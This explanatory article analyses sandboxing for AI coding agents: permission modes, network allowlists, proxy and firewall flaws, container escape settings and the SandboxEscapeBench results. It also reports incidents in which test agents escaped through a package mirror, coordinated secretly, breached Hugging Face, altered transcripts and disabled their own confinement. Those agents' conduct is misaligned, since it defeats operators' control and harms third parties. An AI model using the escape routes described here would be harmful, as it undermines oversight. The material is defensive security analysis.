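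A longer denylist wouldn't be practical in most cases. Complete blocking would require adding an average of 217 commands for reading and 54 for deletion. Permission changes required only 3, so a denylist may work for a narrow operation that few programs can perform, though its author would still have to update it whenever someone installed new software.

Chen and Lin assume that the denylist is the only protection and that the attacker knows its contents and can choose the agent's commands. A denylist is more useful against accidents, because a model about to delete the wrong folder will probably use a common command. It is less useful against a model that looks for another way after a refusal. A sandbox that makes the file inaccessible is a stronger protection in both cases, because it works whichever command the model chooses. Rashidi notes that none of the surveyed papers on isolation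 has tested its defence against such denylist failures, so the size of that benefit is unmeasured.

### Running a command again without the sandbox

When the sandbox blocks a command and Claude Code's model asks to run it again outside, the permission mode determines who decides, unless a rule already covers the command:

| Permission mode | Who approves the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of file edits | The user |
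| Auto | A second model, which reviews the command |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody, because the command runs |

`dontAsk` and `bypassPermissions` both avoid prompts, but a blocked command stays blocked only under `dontAsk`, which makes it much safer for an agent that works overnight. An operator who needs `bypassPermissions` can add a rule that requires a prompt for every unsandboxed retry. The rule applies even in that mode and takes precedence over rules that allow the command.

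When Claude Code does ask, the prompt is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". Ana has to notice the word "unsandboxed", because the command may look the same as one she has approved many times. If she approves it, the command can access everything her account can, not just the file or server the sandbox blocked.

Codex also asks the user by default, but the operator can send these requests to a reviewer instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent that only decides whether an action may cross the sandbox's boundary. It looks for signs that the action would send secrets to an untrusted destination, search for credentials, weaken security or cause irreversible damage. It can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and it always refuses critical ones. If the review fails or takes too long, the action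 doesn't run.

A reviewer agent isn't subject to approval fatigue, but it can still make mistakes. It reads a transcript of the session, which may include the same injected text that misled the main agent. It is probably better than a user who approves everything without reading, but unlike a kernel rule, it isn't an independent barrier.

### Narrow exceptions and broad ones

How long an exception lasts and how much it permits are separate questions. Suppose a build tool fails because it can't write to a cache folder in Ana's home folder. In Claude Code, she has four ways to get it working:

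| Exception | How long it lasts | What the tool can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one retry | One run | Everything in Ana's account |
| Add a rule that allows the command | Until someone removes the rule | The sandbox's limits at first, but everything on a retry |
| Exclude the command from the sandbox | Until someone removes the entry | Everything in Ana's account, on every run |
| Make the cache folder writable | Until someone removes the folder from the list | The shop policy plus one folder |

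The last option is the best here, and Anthropic recommends it for tools that need just one more folder. It permanently stops the interruptions and keeps the tool in the sandbox. The main risk is choosing a folder that host programs run files from, because an agent could plant something there, as it could in the workspace.

Some tools, such as Docker, can't work inside the sandbox, so a developer who uses Docker with Claude Code has to exclude it or approve its retries. Anthropic warns about commands such as `docker compose`, which follows instructions in a project file. If the agent can edit that file, it can decide what the excluded command does on the host, so a narrow exclusion is not enough by itself. Ana can also require a prompt for each run, but the prompt only helps if she checks whether the file has changed.

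Excluding a command from the sandbox to get around one limit can remove other limits too. On macOS, Git can't connect to a server over SSH from inside Claude Code's sandbox. If a user fixes this by excluding Git's network commands, those commands can contact any server, not just the permitted ones, and the sandbox's file limits no longer apply to them. Switching the project to HTTPS makes the exclusion unnecessary.

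Approvals for individual servers can also outlast the command that needed them. In manual mode, a plain "Yes" permits the server for the rest of the session. In auto mode, the second model can approve a server for just one command. The shorter approval seems better for an unfamiliar server, since later commands may be unrelated to the reason for the first request.

The argument for accepting broader exceptions is that constant prompts don't protect anyone. Chen and Lin cite Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of approval requests, and conclude that asking the user is now largely the same as allowing the command. That goes slightly further than the figure supports, because most requests during ordinary work probably deserve approval. Still, the figure shows that a harmful request would arrive among many harmless ones, when the user is used to saying yes.

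The sensible response is to remove the harmless prompts without removing the limits. The sandbox can approve routine commands automatically, and Ana can add the few folders and servers that her tools need. The remaining prompts would mostly be requests to leave the sandbox, and she could give each one more attention. Codex also has a setting that automatically refuses chosen kinds of request, so Ana could, for example, refuse all requests to leave the sandbox but still answer prompts from MCP servers.

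### Authorising each tool call

A sandbox can't tell whether an action makes sense for the business. If it lets an agent contact a bank, it can't distinguish a payment of $50 from one of $500. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a separate check for this, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. The check works as follows:

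1. The runtime pauses the tool call and sends it to the checker.
2. The checker refuses the call if the passport isn't active or doesn't include that kind of action.
3. It finds the policy for the action and compares the call's arguments, such as an amount, with the limits in the passport.
4. It refuses if the call breaks any rule or if it can't find the policy.
5. Otherwise it permits the call. It signs a record of the decision in either case.

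No language model takes part in the decision, so persuading the agent doesn't change it. In Uchibeke's tests, the check took a median of 53 milliseconds on a hosted service, not counting the time to reach the service, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine.

Uchibeke tested the idea in a public contest, where people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised payments. At the easiest level, 74.6% of attempts succeeded (588 of 788), but none of the 879 attempts at the hardest level did, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

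The check was present at both levels, so the drop from 74.6% to 0% doesn't measure the effect of adding it. The policy at the easiest level permitted payments to anyone and had high limits, while the policy at the hardest level permitted no payments. Participants also chose which levels to try. The result shows that no participant talked their way past the check, but not how well a policy would work for an agent that has to make some payments.

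Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, later made a better comparison by replaying 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the check. At the three levels where the policy permitted some recipients and forbade others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (about 0.2%) without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The check still allowed 25,370 payments, so it didn't get this result by refusing every payment.

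The check helps, but much less than the first pair of figures suggests, because the models rarely paid a forbidden recipient even without it. Half of the bad outcomes at these levels came from 2 of the 790 contest sessions, so the 0.2% rate could be quite different with other attackers. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, so independent tests would make the result more convincing.

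Both results assume that the runtime sends every call to the checker, that the checker applies the policy correctly, and that nobody else has the signing key. In Claude Code, the check runs as a hook, so someone who can edit the runtime's settings may be able to remove it. The check therefore depends on the protection of settings files and can't replace the sandbox. It also judges each call separately, so an agent could make several small payments that together exceed what the operator intended.

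Uchibeke states that the payment results are not evidence about code execution. Code execution is probably a harder problem, because a shell command is free text, whereas a payment has an amount and a recipient that a rule can compare with limits. A check on free text can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, as the denylists were. The method would suit Ana's deployment broker much better than her agent's shell, because a request to publish a particular version has only one argument to check.

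## Network limits and the services a sandbox can reach

A network request specifies its destination in several places, and different programs may read different ones. A destination allowlist works only if every program that handles the request finds the same destination.

### The path of an outgoing request

When Ana's agent installs a package, the request usually goes through these steps:

1. A program looks up the numerical address of `registry.npmjs.org` in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of server names.
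2. The request reaches a proxy or firewall outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy or firewall compares the destination with the policy.
4. If the policy permits the destination, the connection opens.
5. The server at that address reads the request and chooses which of its websites or services will answer.

The name check and the address lookup can happen in either order. In Claude Code, the command gives the proxy a hostname, and the proxy checks it before looking up the address. The table compares this with Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service that runs code in microVMs. It draws on Anthropic's documentation and Tuttle (2026), *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*.

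| Step | Claude Code | Vercel Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The proxy looks up permitted names on the host | The firewall filters lookups with the same list of names |
| Route out | Only through the proxy | The firewall intercepts every outgoing TCP connection |
| Check | The name that the command gave the proxy | The name at the start of the encrypted connection, and the address |
| Contents of the request | Normally not inspected | Inspected only for servers with a rule that needs it |

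An encrypted web connection starts with an unencrypted message in which the client names the server it is connecting to. Vercel's firewall compares that name with the allowlist. The encrypted request that follows contains a second name, in the `Host` header, which the server uses to choose a website.

Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that a program could put a permitted name in the first message and a different name in the header. If the server accepts the mismatch, the request may reach a website that the operator never allowed. Many hosting companies reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't block them by default. An operator can prevent this by adding a rule that rewrites the header, or by allowing only servers that don't also host other people's sites.

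The firewall has to decrypt the request to rewrite the header. Cloudflare (2026) does this for all encrypted web traffic from its sandboxes, using a unique key for each sandbox. Its proxy can then check the whole request and add credentials that never enter the sandbox. However, the proxy can read everything the agent sends, and a program with its own list of trusted certificates may refuse to connect until someone configures it.

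Address rules can also undo name rules. Vercel applies the two separately and permits a connection if either allows it. If an operator allows a range of private addresses, perhaps for a database, and lists no server names, the sandbox can also look up any name on the internet.

According to Docker's documentation from March 2026, its default policy blocks private addresses but, to save time, skips the address check for servers the operator has explicitly allowed. If an allowed name resolved to a private address, the connection would presumably go through. Vercel's rule is safer because a forbidden address range overrides an allowed name.

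### Name lookups as a way out

A DNS lookup normally reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner, so a program can send data out of the sandbox by hiding it in the name it looks up. Blocking ordinary connections therefore doesn't isolate a sandbox if lookups still work.

The security company BeyondTrust found this problem in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents. Its "sandbox" mode allowed DNS lookups despite a setting for no network access, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). The finding has a severity score of 7.5 but no CVE number. Amazon learned of it in September 2025, decided the service was working as intended, and advised customers who need full isolation to use its private-network (VPC) mode. It also recommended a DNS firewall to filter lookups.

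Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that Amazon changed its documentation instead of the software. Amazon now states in the documentation that the mode permits lookups. Earlier customers were not told this, and during BeyondTrust's tests the service still reported that network access was off.

The harm also depended on the cloud role the operator gave the service. A default role from Amazon's starter kit could include read access to every storage bucket in the account. A role limited to one bucket would have left much less to steal, even with lookups allowed.

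### When components read the same destination differently

Claude Code's proxy had a flaw of this kind after Anthropic fixed the empty-list problem. Its allowlist check compared the end of a server name with an entry such as `*.google.com`, but the operating system's lookup function treated a certain character as the end of the name and ignored the rest. The proxy could therefore approve one server and connect to another.

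The flaw affected versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89 when the allowlist contained a wildcard, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.90 on 1 April 2026. An exact entry, like the one in the shop policy, would probably not have matched the misleading name. Researcher Aonan Guan published the flaw on 20 May. Anthropic issued no separate advisory, but told SecurityWeek that it had found and fixed the flaw before receiving Guan's report, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*.

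In *Claude Code's Sandbox Was Bypassable for Five and a Half Months*, a developer writing as yurukusa (2026) claims that trying to contact a forbidden website after each update would have caught both network flaws. The acceptance test includes such a request, but it would have missed this flaw because the proxy correctly blocked ordinary forbidden names. The reliable fix, similar to the one for file paths, is to reject malformed names and then use the same interpreted name for the check, the lookup and the connection.

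Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains how the security startup AIR exploited a Vercel flaw reported in October 2026. AIR used a specially made certificate to make an approved server contact an unapproved one. The firewall treated the approved server as the destination, but that server took a further destination from the certificate. The sandbox never connected to the unapproved server itself, so its firewall had no connection to block.

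AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to work out a fix. Vercel hadn't released one when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October, and hadn't responded to a request for comment. Until a fix is available, operators can limit the damage by keeping credentials out of the sandbox and letting it connect to as few servers as possible.

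A proxy that adds credentials to requests must also check where it sends them. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which keeps keys in a proxy on the host. After a change to a third-party agent kit, the proxy could send a key to a server that the user hadn't approved for that key, when it should have asked for approval again. The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0, and version 0.55.0 fixed it on 30 November 2026 by enforcing the approved destinations.

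### An allowed service brings its own access

An allowlist describes the servers that a sandbox can contact directly, but those servers have connections of their own. If A is the allowlist and R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of servers that its *n* entries can contact, then

possible reach = A ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ.

This is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use, since most servers won't contact an address just because a stranger asks. But some are designed to, such as services that take screenshots of web pages, and others can have flaws that make them do it. An allowlist with a single such entry can give a sandbox access to much of the internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that operators overlook this because they usually judge an entry only by the data that could leave through it.

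Even the intended functions of a service can allow more than an agent needs. Ana allows `registry.npmjs.org` so that her agent can download packages, but people also use it to publish them. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the server's name, so it can't allow downloads while blocking uploads. An agent that found a publishing key, or received one in an injected instruction, could upload private files to the registry without contacting any other server.

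### The package mirror in OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the sandbox mattered more than it would in an ordinary product. The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software, so OpenAI let them contact a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries.

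According to OpenAI's technical report, the package mirror was meant to allow necessary installations while reducing direct access to the outside. This assumed that the mirror would only be used for packages. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the mirror's software, JFrog's Artifactory, to make it contact other servers for them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

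OpenAI had earlier chances to notice, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. The technical report gives these details:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the mirror for messages, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July |
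| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | The mirror had failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to the mirror's accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

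The July rebuild is the strongest evidence that fixing individual flaws wasn't enough. OpenAI had removed the agents' shared login details and blocked the functions they had abused. Less than two days after the new mirror came online, an agent again reached the internet through it. The mirror could still contact the wider internet, so an agent needed only one other flaw to get out.

The agents first reached the internet through the mirror on 26 May. GitLab's account, published two weeks before OpenAI's report, describes an escape within an hour, which may fairly describe one test run but not the whole period. Some of the July agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained during that period.

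The mirror also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated this part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the mirror, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents needed no software flaw for the first message board, in May, because they used the login details they had received for installing packages. The mirror accepted notes from users even though they only needed to download files.

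The independent account doesn't verify everything in OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's planned changes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked it.

The tasks themselves seem to have contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents given longer to work were more likely to join the board, so the difference may partly reflect how long the agents spent on hard tasks. Still, an operator should check that an agent can finish its job within the policy. One of the first attempts to misuse the mirror came in May, when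 an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't open without internet access.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's changes go beyond repairing Artifactory:

- It removed the mirror from this research environment.
- It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines.
- It is restricting outgoing connections both at the sandbox and, separately, in the surrounding network.
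- It forbids high-risk workloads from reaching the internet either directly or through another service, apart from a cached web service for specific needs.
- It is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits.

The first and fourth changes address the original assumption most directly. The last change matters because a limit doesn't constrain an agent that can edit it. On 19 July, agents obtained cloud credentials and created public entry points that could have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

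The cached web service needs the same scrutiny as the old mirror. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create a repository and a simple proxy on Hugging Face, although the cache was supposed to provide controlled access to web content. OpenAI now lets the service fetch live pages for some lower-risk work, case by case.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert had already reached the on-call staff on 27 June, and the test continued. A new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

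Many of these changes were still in progress when OpenAI published its report in August, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

### Were the evaluation incidents configuration errors?

Anthropic and Meta also had incidents during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which took place in April. A malicious package from one model ran on 15 systems.

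According to OpenAI's report, the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked in OpenAI's own research environment and used a mirror that OpenAI hosted. For this incident, the report contradicts ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, which states that Irregular, an outside provider, hosted the test environments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* states that OpenAI later clarified that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate.

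Not all of these incidents were purely configuration errors. In OpenAI's case, the agents exploited several software flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about, and no setting was supposed to permit what they did. But OpenAI's configuration choices made those flaws much more useful for escaping the sandbox. Many workloads shared one set of login details, the mirror could reach the open internet, and it accepted messages from agents that should have been isolated.

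The acceptance test's harmless request to a forbidden website should reveal a test environment left open to the internet by mistake. In OpenAI's environment, that request would have failed and the test would have passed, so finding the weakness required checking what the mirror itself could contact.

ITPro reports that Meta's agents broke out of containment during testing but doesn't identify the setting or flaw responsible, which makes this case harder to classify.

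### Control interfaces within reach

A runtime's control interface is a particularly dangerous service to leave within reach, because an agent that can use it can switch the sandbox off without having to break it.

DeepSeek Harness, an open-source coding agent from DeepSeek, had a control interface on a local network port. According to the CVE record in OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), the program used a request's `Host` header to determine whether to trust it. The client writes that header, so it doesn't show where the request came from. The flaw affected versions before 0.1.2-alpha.1 and has a severity score of 9.4. According to Lutra Security's copy of the record, *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), an attacker without a password or key could run commands with full access, remove the approval requirement and read every stored conversation.

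The record confirms that an attacker could take control, but describes the attacker only in general terms. OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* claims more specifically that a sandboxed agent could switch off its own restrictions under the default settings. On Linux, the sandbox restricted files but shared the host's network, so sandboxed commands could contact the local port. VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* credits OX Security's researchers with finding the flaw.

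*DeepSeek Harness Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agents Disable Their Own Confinement* (Callahan, 2026) also describes a test in which OX Security started two sessions with the same settings and used the flaw in only one. The sandbox blocked a write outside the workspace in the ordinary session, but the other session could make the same write, so it is unlikely that the sandbox had been off from the start.

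The header check was meant to stop a malicious website from using the developer's browser to contact the local port. It relies on the fact that a web page can't choose its own `Host` header, so it doesn't stop a shell command, which can. The record identifies the missing check as one on the connection's real origin. That would keep out attackers on other machines, but it might not stop a sandboxed command that shares the host's network, since that connection also comes from the host. It is safer to require a secret that the sandbox can't read and to block the sandbox from reaching the port.

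OX Security disclosed the flaw to VulnCheck on 24 August 2026. DeepSeek released the fix three days later, and on 30 August the researchers confirmed that it worked. The record followed on 8 September. Callahan found no evidence of attacks beyond the research.

Other control interfaces need similar care, including Docker's socket and cloud metadata services, which can give credentials to programs on the machine. Docker's default policy blocks sandboxes from reaching metadata services, private networks and the host's local services. On macOS, anyone who turns on Claude Code's `allowLocalBinding` should first check which local services accept requests without a password.

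### Rules for a safer network policy

Ana should list only the exact names of servers the current task needs. A wildcard may cover servers she has never heard of, and wildcards exposed Claude Code users to the proxy flaw. She can also limit when a server is available. On Vercel, for instance, she could allow the package registry during installation, then block all traffic before running untrusted code. New Vercel sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, so she would have to set the first policy when creating the sandbox and later confirm that the policy change succeeded before continuing.

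In Vercel's firewall, a rule for certain paths can add a credential to matching requests, but other requests still go through without the credential. To limit requests to part of a server, the operator has to add a final rule that rejects everything else.

If a sandbox needs a package mirror, the mirror should do as little as possible. GitLab recommends blocking the mirror's administration, configuration and token-renewal functions, because a program that installs packages doesn't need them. The mirror should be able to contact only the registries it serves, and its operators should secure it as if it were open to the internet. OpenAI's experience suggests that each sandbox should also have its own login details and that agents should have no way to write to the mirror.

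Restricting the mirror's connections would have made the OpenAI escape much harder, but might not have stopped data from leaving. The agents stored data in an account on a public artifact platform, using login details that someone had exposed online. If the permitted registries accept uploads, the mirror's operators also have to block uploads from the mirror.

Every control interface should require authentication, even if it accepts only local connections. The authentication secret must not be in any file or environment variable that sandboxed commands can read. Ana can add to the acceptance test by asking the agent to connect to the runtime's local port without sending any instructions over the connection. The attempt should fail.

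Logs should also be stored outside the sandbox, and the component that enforces a limit should write them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, usually to hide how the agents had obtained an answer. The changes were small. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the investigators and the monitors read different records. That possibility is a good reason to keep an independent record of network traffic.

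In the DeepSeek Harness test, the log recorded the agent's change to its own policy as the user's. A log should therefore identify which process and connection made a request, not just label it as the user's or the agent's. Docker's network log lists each sandbox's permitted and blocked requests by server. In cases like the Vercel flaw, however, such a log would show only an ordinary connection to an approved server. If Ana runs her own mirror, she would also need to record the connections it makes and set an alert for any server that isn't a package registry.

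## Containers, virtual machines and language interpreters

File and network rules protect Ana only while the agent stays inside the sandbox that enforces them. How easily it can escape depends largely on what the sandbox shares with the host, because a flaw in a shared part can let the agent out.

### What each kind of isolation shares

| Isolation | What it shares with the host | What an agent would need to escape |
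|---|---|---|
| Language interpreter | The runtime's process and memory | A way to reach one function or object that the interpreter should have withheld |
| Operating-system rules on a process | The kernel, and whatever files and services the rules leave visible | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules |
| Ordinary container | The kernel and any mounted folders | A flaw in the kernel or the container software |
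| gVisor container | The kernel, but through far fewer kinds of request, and any mounted folders | A flaw in gVisor, and usually another in the host kernel |
| Virtual machine, including Firecracker | The hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines, and any mounted folders | A flaw in the hypervisor or its imitation hardware |

The last column assumes that the operator has configured the sandbox well. A careless mount or setting can let an agent escape any of these sandboxes even if the software has no flaw.

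gVisor handles most system calls itself, which leaves less of the host's kernel exposed than in an ordinary container. The price is speed, mainly for programs that make many system calls, such as a package installer that writes thousands of small files.

An agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel inside a Firecracker microVM controls the guest but still has to get past the hypervisor. Firecracker emulates very little hardware, so there is less code to attack. A microVM generally provides stronger isolation than a gVisor container, but a gVisor container with no mounted folders is safer than a virtual machine with the host's whole disk mounted.

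The right isolation method also depends on who will use the product. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's computer. Claude Code uses operating-system rules and sometimes asks the user for approval, on the assumption that a developer can judge a shell command. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine because its users often can't judge shell commands.

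At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could exempt a command from the sandbox. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them needed to work with other programs there. A product described as running in a virtual machine may thus run only some of its parts in one.

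Stronger isolation does not prevent attackers from misusing services the policy permits. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, which accept file uploads. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

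### Settings that cancel a container's isolation

Four Docker settings can undo most of a container's protection:

| Setting | What the agent can reach | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | The host's devices, including its disks | Grant only the specific right that a tool needs |
| Writable host mount | Every file in the mounted folder, including any that host programs later run | Mount only the workspace, and make everything else read-only |
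| Host networking | Services on the host that accept local connections | A private network with a proxy |
| Mounted Docker socket | Anything Docker can do on the host | A separate copy of Docker inside a virtual machine |

Linux divides an administrator's powers into separate rights called capabilities, and Docker normally withholds the most dangerous ones. Docker's privileged mode grants them all and removes other protections. People often turn it on because a tool failed when it lacked one capability. Even a single capability can be dangerous, since some let a program read any file on the host or load code into its kernel.

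The risk of exposing the Docker socket is easy to underestimate because the socket looks like an ordinary file. Docker usually runs on the host as an administrator and carries out any request that arrives through the socket. An agent in a container with access to the socket can therefore start another container with whatever mounts and privileges it chooses. The first container's limits stay in force, but they don't apply to Docker. Mounting the socket as read-only doesn't help, because that protects the file from changes without blocking requests. If Docker runs under the user's account instead of the administrator's, the agent gets only what the user can access, but that still includes everything the user wanted to protect.

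Developers mount the Docker socket so that agents can run tests. Many projects start a database in a container for their tests, and an agent that can't do this can't check its own work. Pillar found that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all left Docker's control interface accessible, so the problem extends beyond careless hobby projects.

### What security-testing tools grant by default

Security-testing agents look for weaknesses in other people's systems, so they are especially likely to encounter a hostile one. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined 12 popular open-source agents of this kind. They assumed that an attacker controls the system under test and tries to turn the agent against the person running it. They used each tool's default settings, but switched on any optional sandbox or guardrail and replaced default passwords.

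Attacks reached the operator's machine in some form through 10 of the 12 tools, but three of those 10 have no operating-system sandbox to escape. Seven of the nine tools with a container let an attacker through, which is the more informative figure. According to the paper's text, eight tools allowed full code execution on the host, but its summary table appears to mark nine.

The paper also lists the extra permissions that eight of the containerised tools grant. The next table compares three of these settings with the result:

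| Tool | Privileged mode | Host networking | Docker socket | Result on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Controlling container only | Yes | Controlling container, in the development set-up | Code execution |
| DarkMoon | No | Yes | Yes | Code execution |
| AIRecon | No | Yes | No | Code execution |
| PentestAgent | Yes | No | No | Code execution |
| PentAGI | No | No | Controlling container only | Code execution |
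| PentestGPT | No | No | No | Code execution |
| RedAmon | No | No | No | Network access |
| STRIX | No | No | No | No reliable route found |

All five tools with at least one of these settings allowed code execution on the host, compared with one of the three without any. Eight tools are too few to show how much each setting matters, and some of the escapes relied on other weaknesses. In AIRecon, for example, host networking let the container reach a control service on the host that could run code and required no password. Either a private network or a password would have blocked this route.

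A writable mount is risky even when it doesn't lead directly to the host. RedAmon mounted a folder of its own source code in the container with write access, so an attacker could change that code and the change would survive when the operator replaced the container. Pasquini and colleagues found a similarly durable foothold in 10 of the 12 tools.

Seven of the tools also had guardrails, such as lists of forbidden commands or websites, but none of the guardrails worked. They checked the model's requests but not what happened in the container afterwards, so an attacker who could run code in the container could bypass them.

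Network scanners need some of the extra permissions to build unusual packets, which Docker doesn't allow by default. Ordinary coding agents rarely need to do this, so the 7 out of 9 figure shouldn't be applied to them. But Pasquini and colleagues also found two mistakes that could occur in any agent runtime: containers had more rights than their tools required, and API keys were stored where the agent's commands ran, although those commands didn't need them.

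One recommendation is to design the system as if the container that runs commands were already hostile. The container should hold no secrets and have as few capabilities as possible, and the program that controls it should run separately. This seems right for coding agents too, because the protection doesn't depend on a model detecting a trick.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Pasquini and colleagues tested what a human attacker could do through an agent. SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues, tests whether a model can find the way out by itself. Its 18 tasks each contain a known weakness:

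- 4 concern Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines;
- 8 concern container settings and the software that starts containers;
- 6 concern the kernel, including its separation of processes.

The researchers rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. Tasks at levels 1 and 2, such as those involving a privileged container or a mounted Docker socket, should take a security professional about half an hour at most. Some tasks at levels 3 to 5 could take up to two hours.

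Testing escapes is dangerous if the agent might succeed, so the benchmark puts one sandbox inside another:

1. The test program starts a virtual machine with no known weaknesses.
2. It places a text file containing a secret phrase in that machine.
3. It starts a container inside the machine, with the task's weakness present.
4. The model gets a shell in the container and instructions to escape and find the phrase.
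5. The run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact phrase.

A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. Each model attempted every task five times, for a planned total of 90 runs per model. The instructions described the work as authorised security testing but didn't name the weakness.

During development, models found four unintended routes to the phrase. Two of them used the virtual machine software's publicly known default login details, which the researchers then replaced. An operator who builds a nested sandbox should also check for default logins, because a default password on the outer machine can let a model bypass the inner container.

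### Original results and the update

In the original runs, GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 49%. Both models solved every task at levels 1 and 2 in every completed run and succeeded in about 40% of runs at level 3. The paper's text reports no success at levels 4 and 5.

The detailed results contradict that last point, since Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of runs on one level 5 task. It had also found an unintended route through an older kernel flaw in that task, which may be why the text doesn't count those successes, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

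The researchers updated the paper after testing newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The number of tasks solved in this table is a count from the detailed results:

| Model | Token limit per run | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once | Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | 9 of 18 | None reported |
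| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | 10 of 18 | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 18 | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 14 of 18 | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 68% | 14 of 18 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 18 of 18 | 14 of 14 |

The update states that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of samples and that Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on all of them. The 56% is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 ÷ 18 = 55.6%), which makes it the right figure to compare with Mythos Preview's 100%. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of individual runs (44 successes), as reported earlier, and Mythos Preview in 84%. The detailed results give 52% for the same 44 successes, apparently because they leave out six runs that didn't finish.

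Part of the improvement may come from the token limit, which caps how much text a model can read and write during a run. The newer models' limit was 40 times as high. In the original tests, success rose by a roughly constant amount each time the limit was multiplied by the same factor. Separating the effect of the limit from that of the models would require running Opus 4.5 with 100 million tokens.

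In all 14 runs that Mythos Preview failed, it had made its own sandbox stop responding. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would probably attract attention and end the agent's work. That is reasonable for measuring escape, but it means the 84% doesn't show what the model could do if something restarted the sandbox automatically. In 18 runs across the newer models, the outer virtual machine stopped responding too, so an agent that never escapes can still interrupt other work on the same machine.

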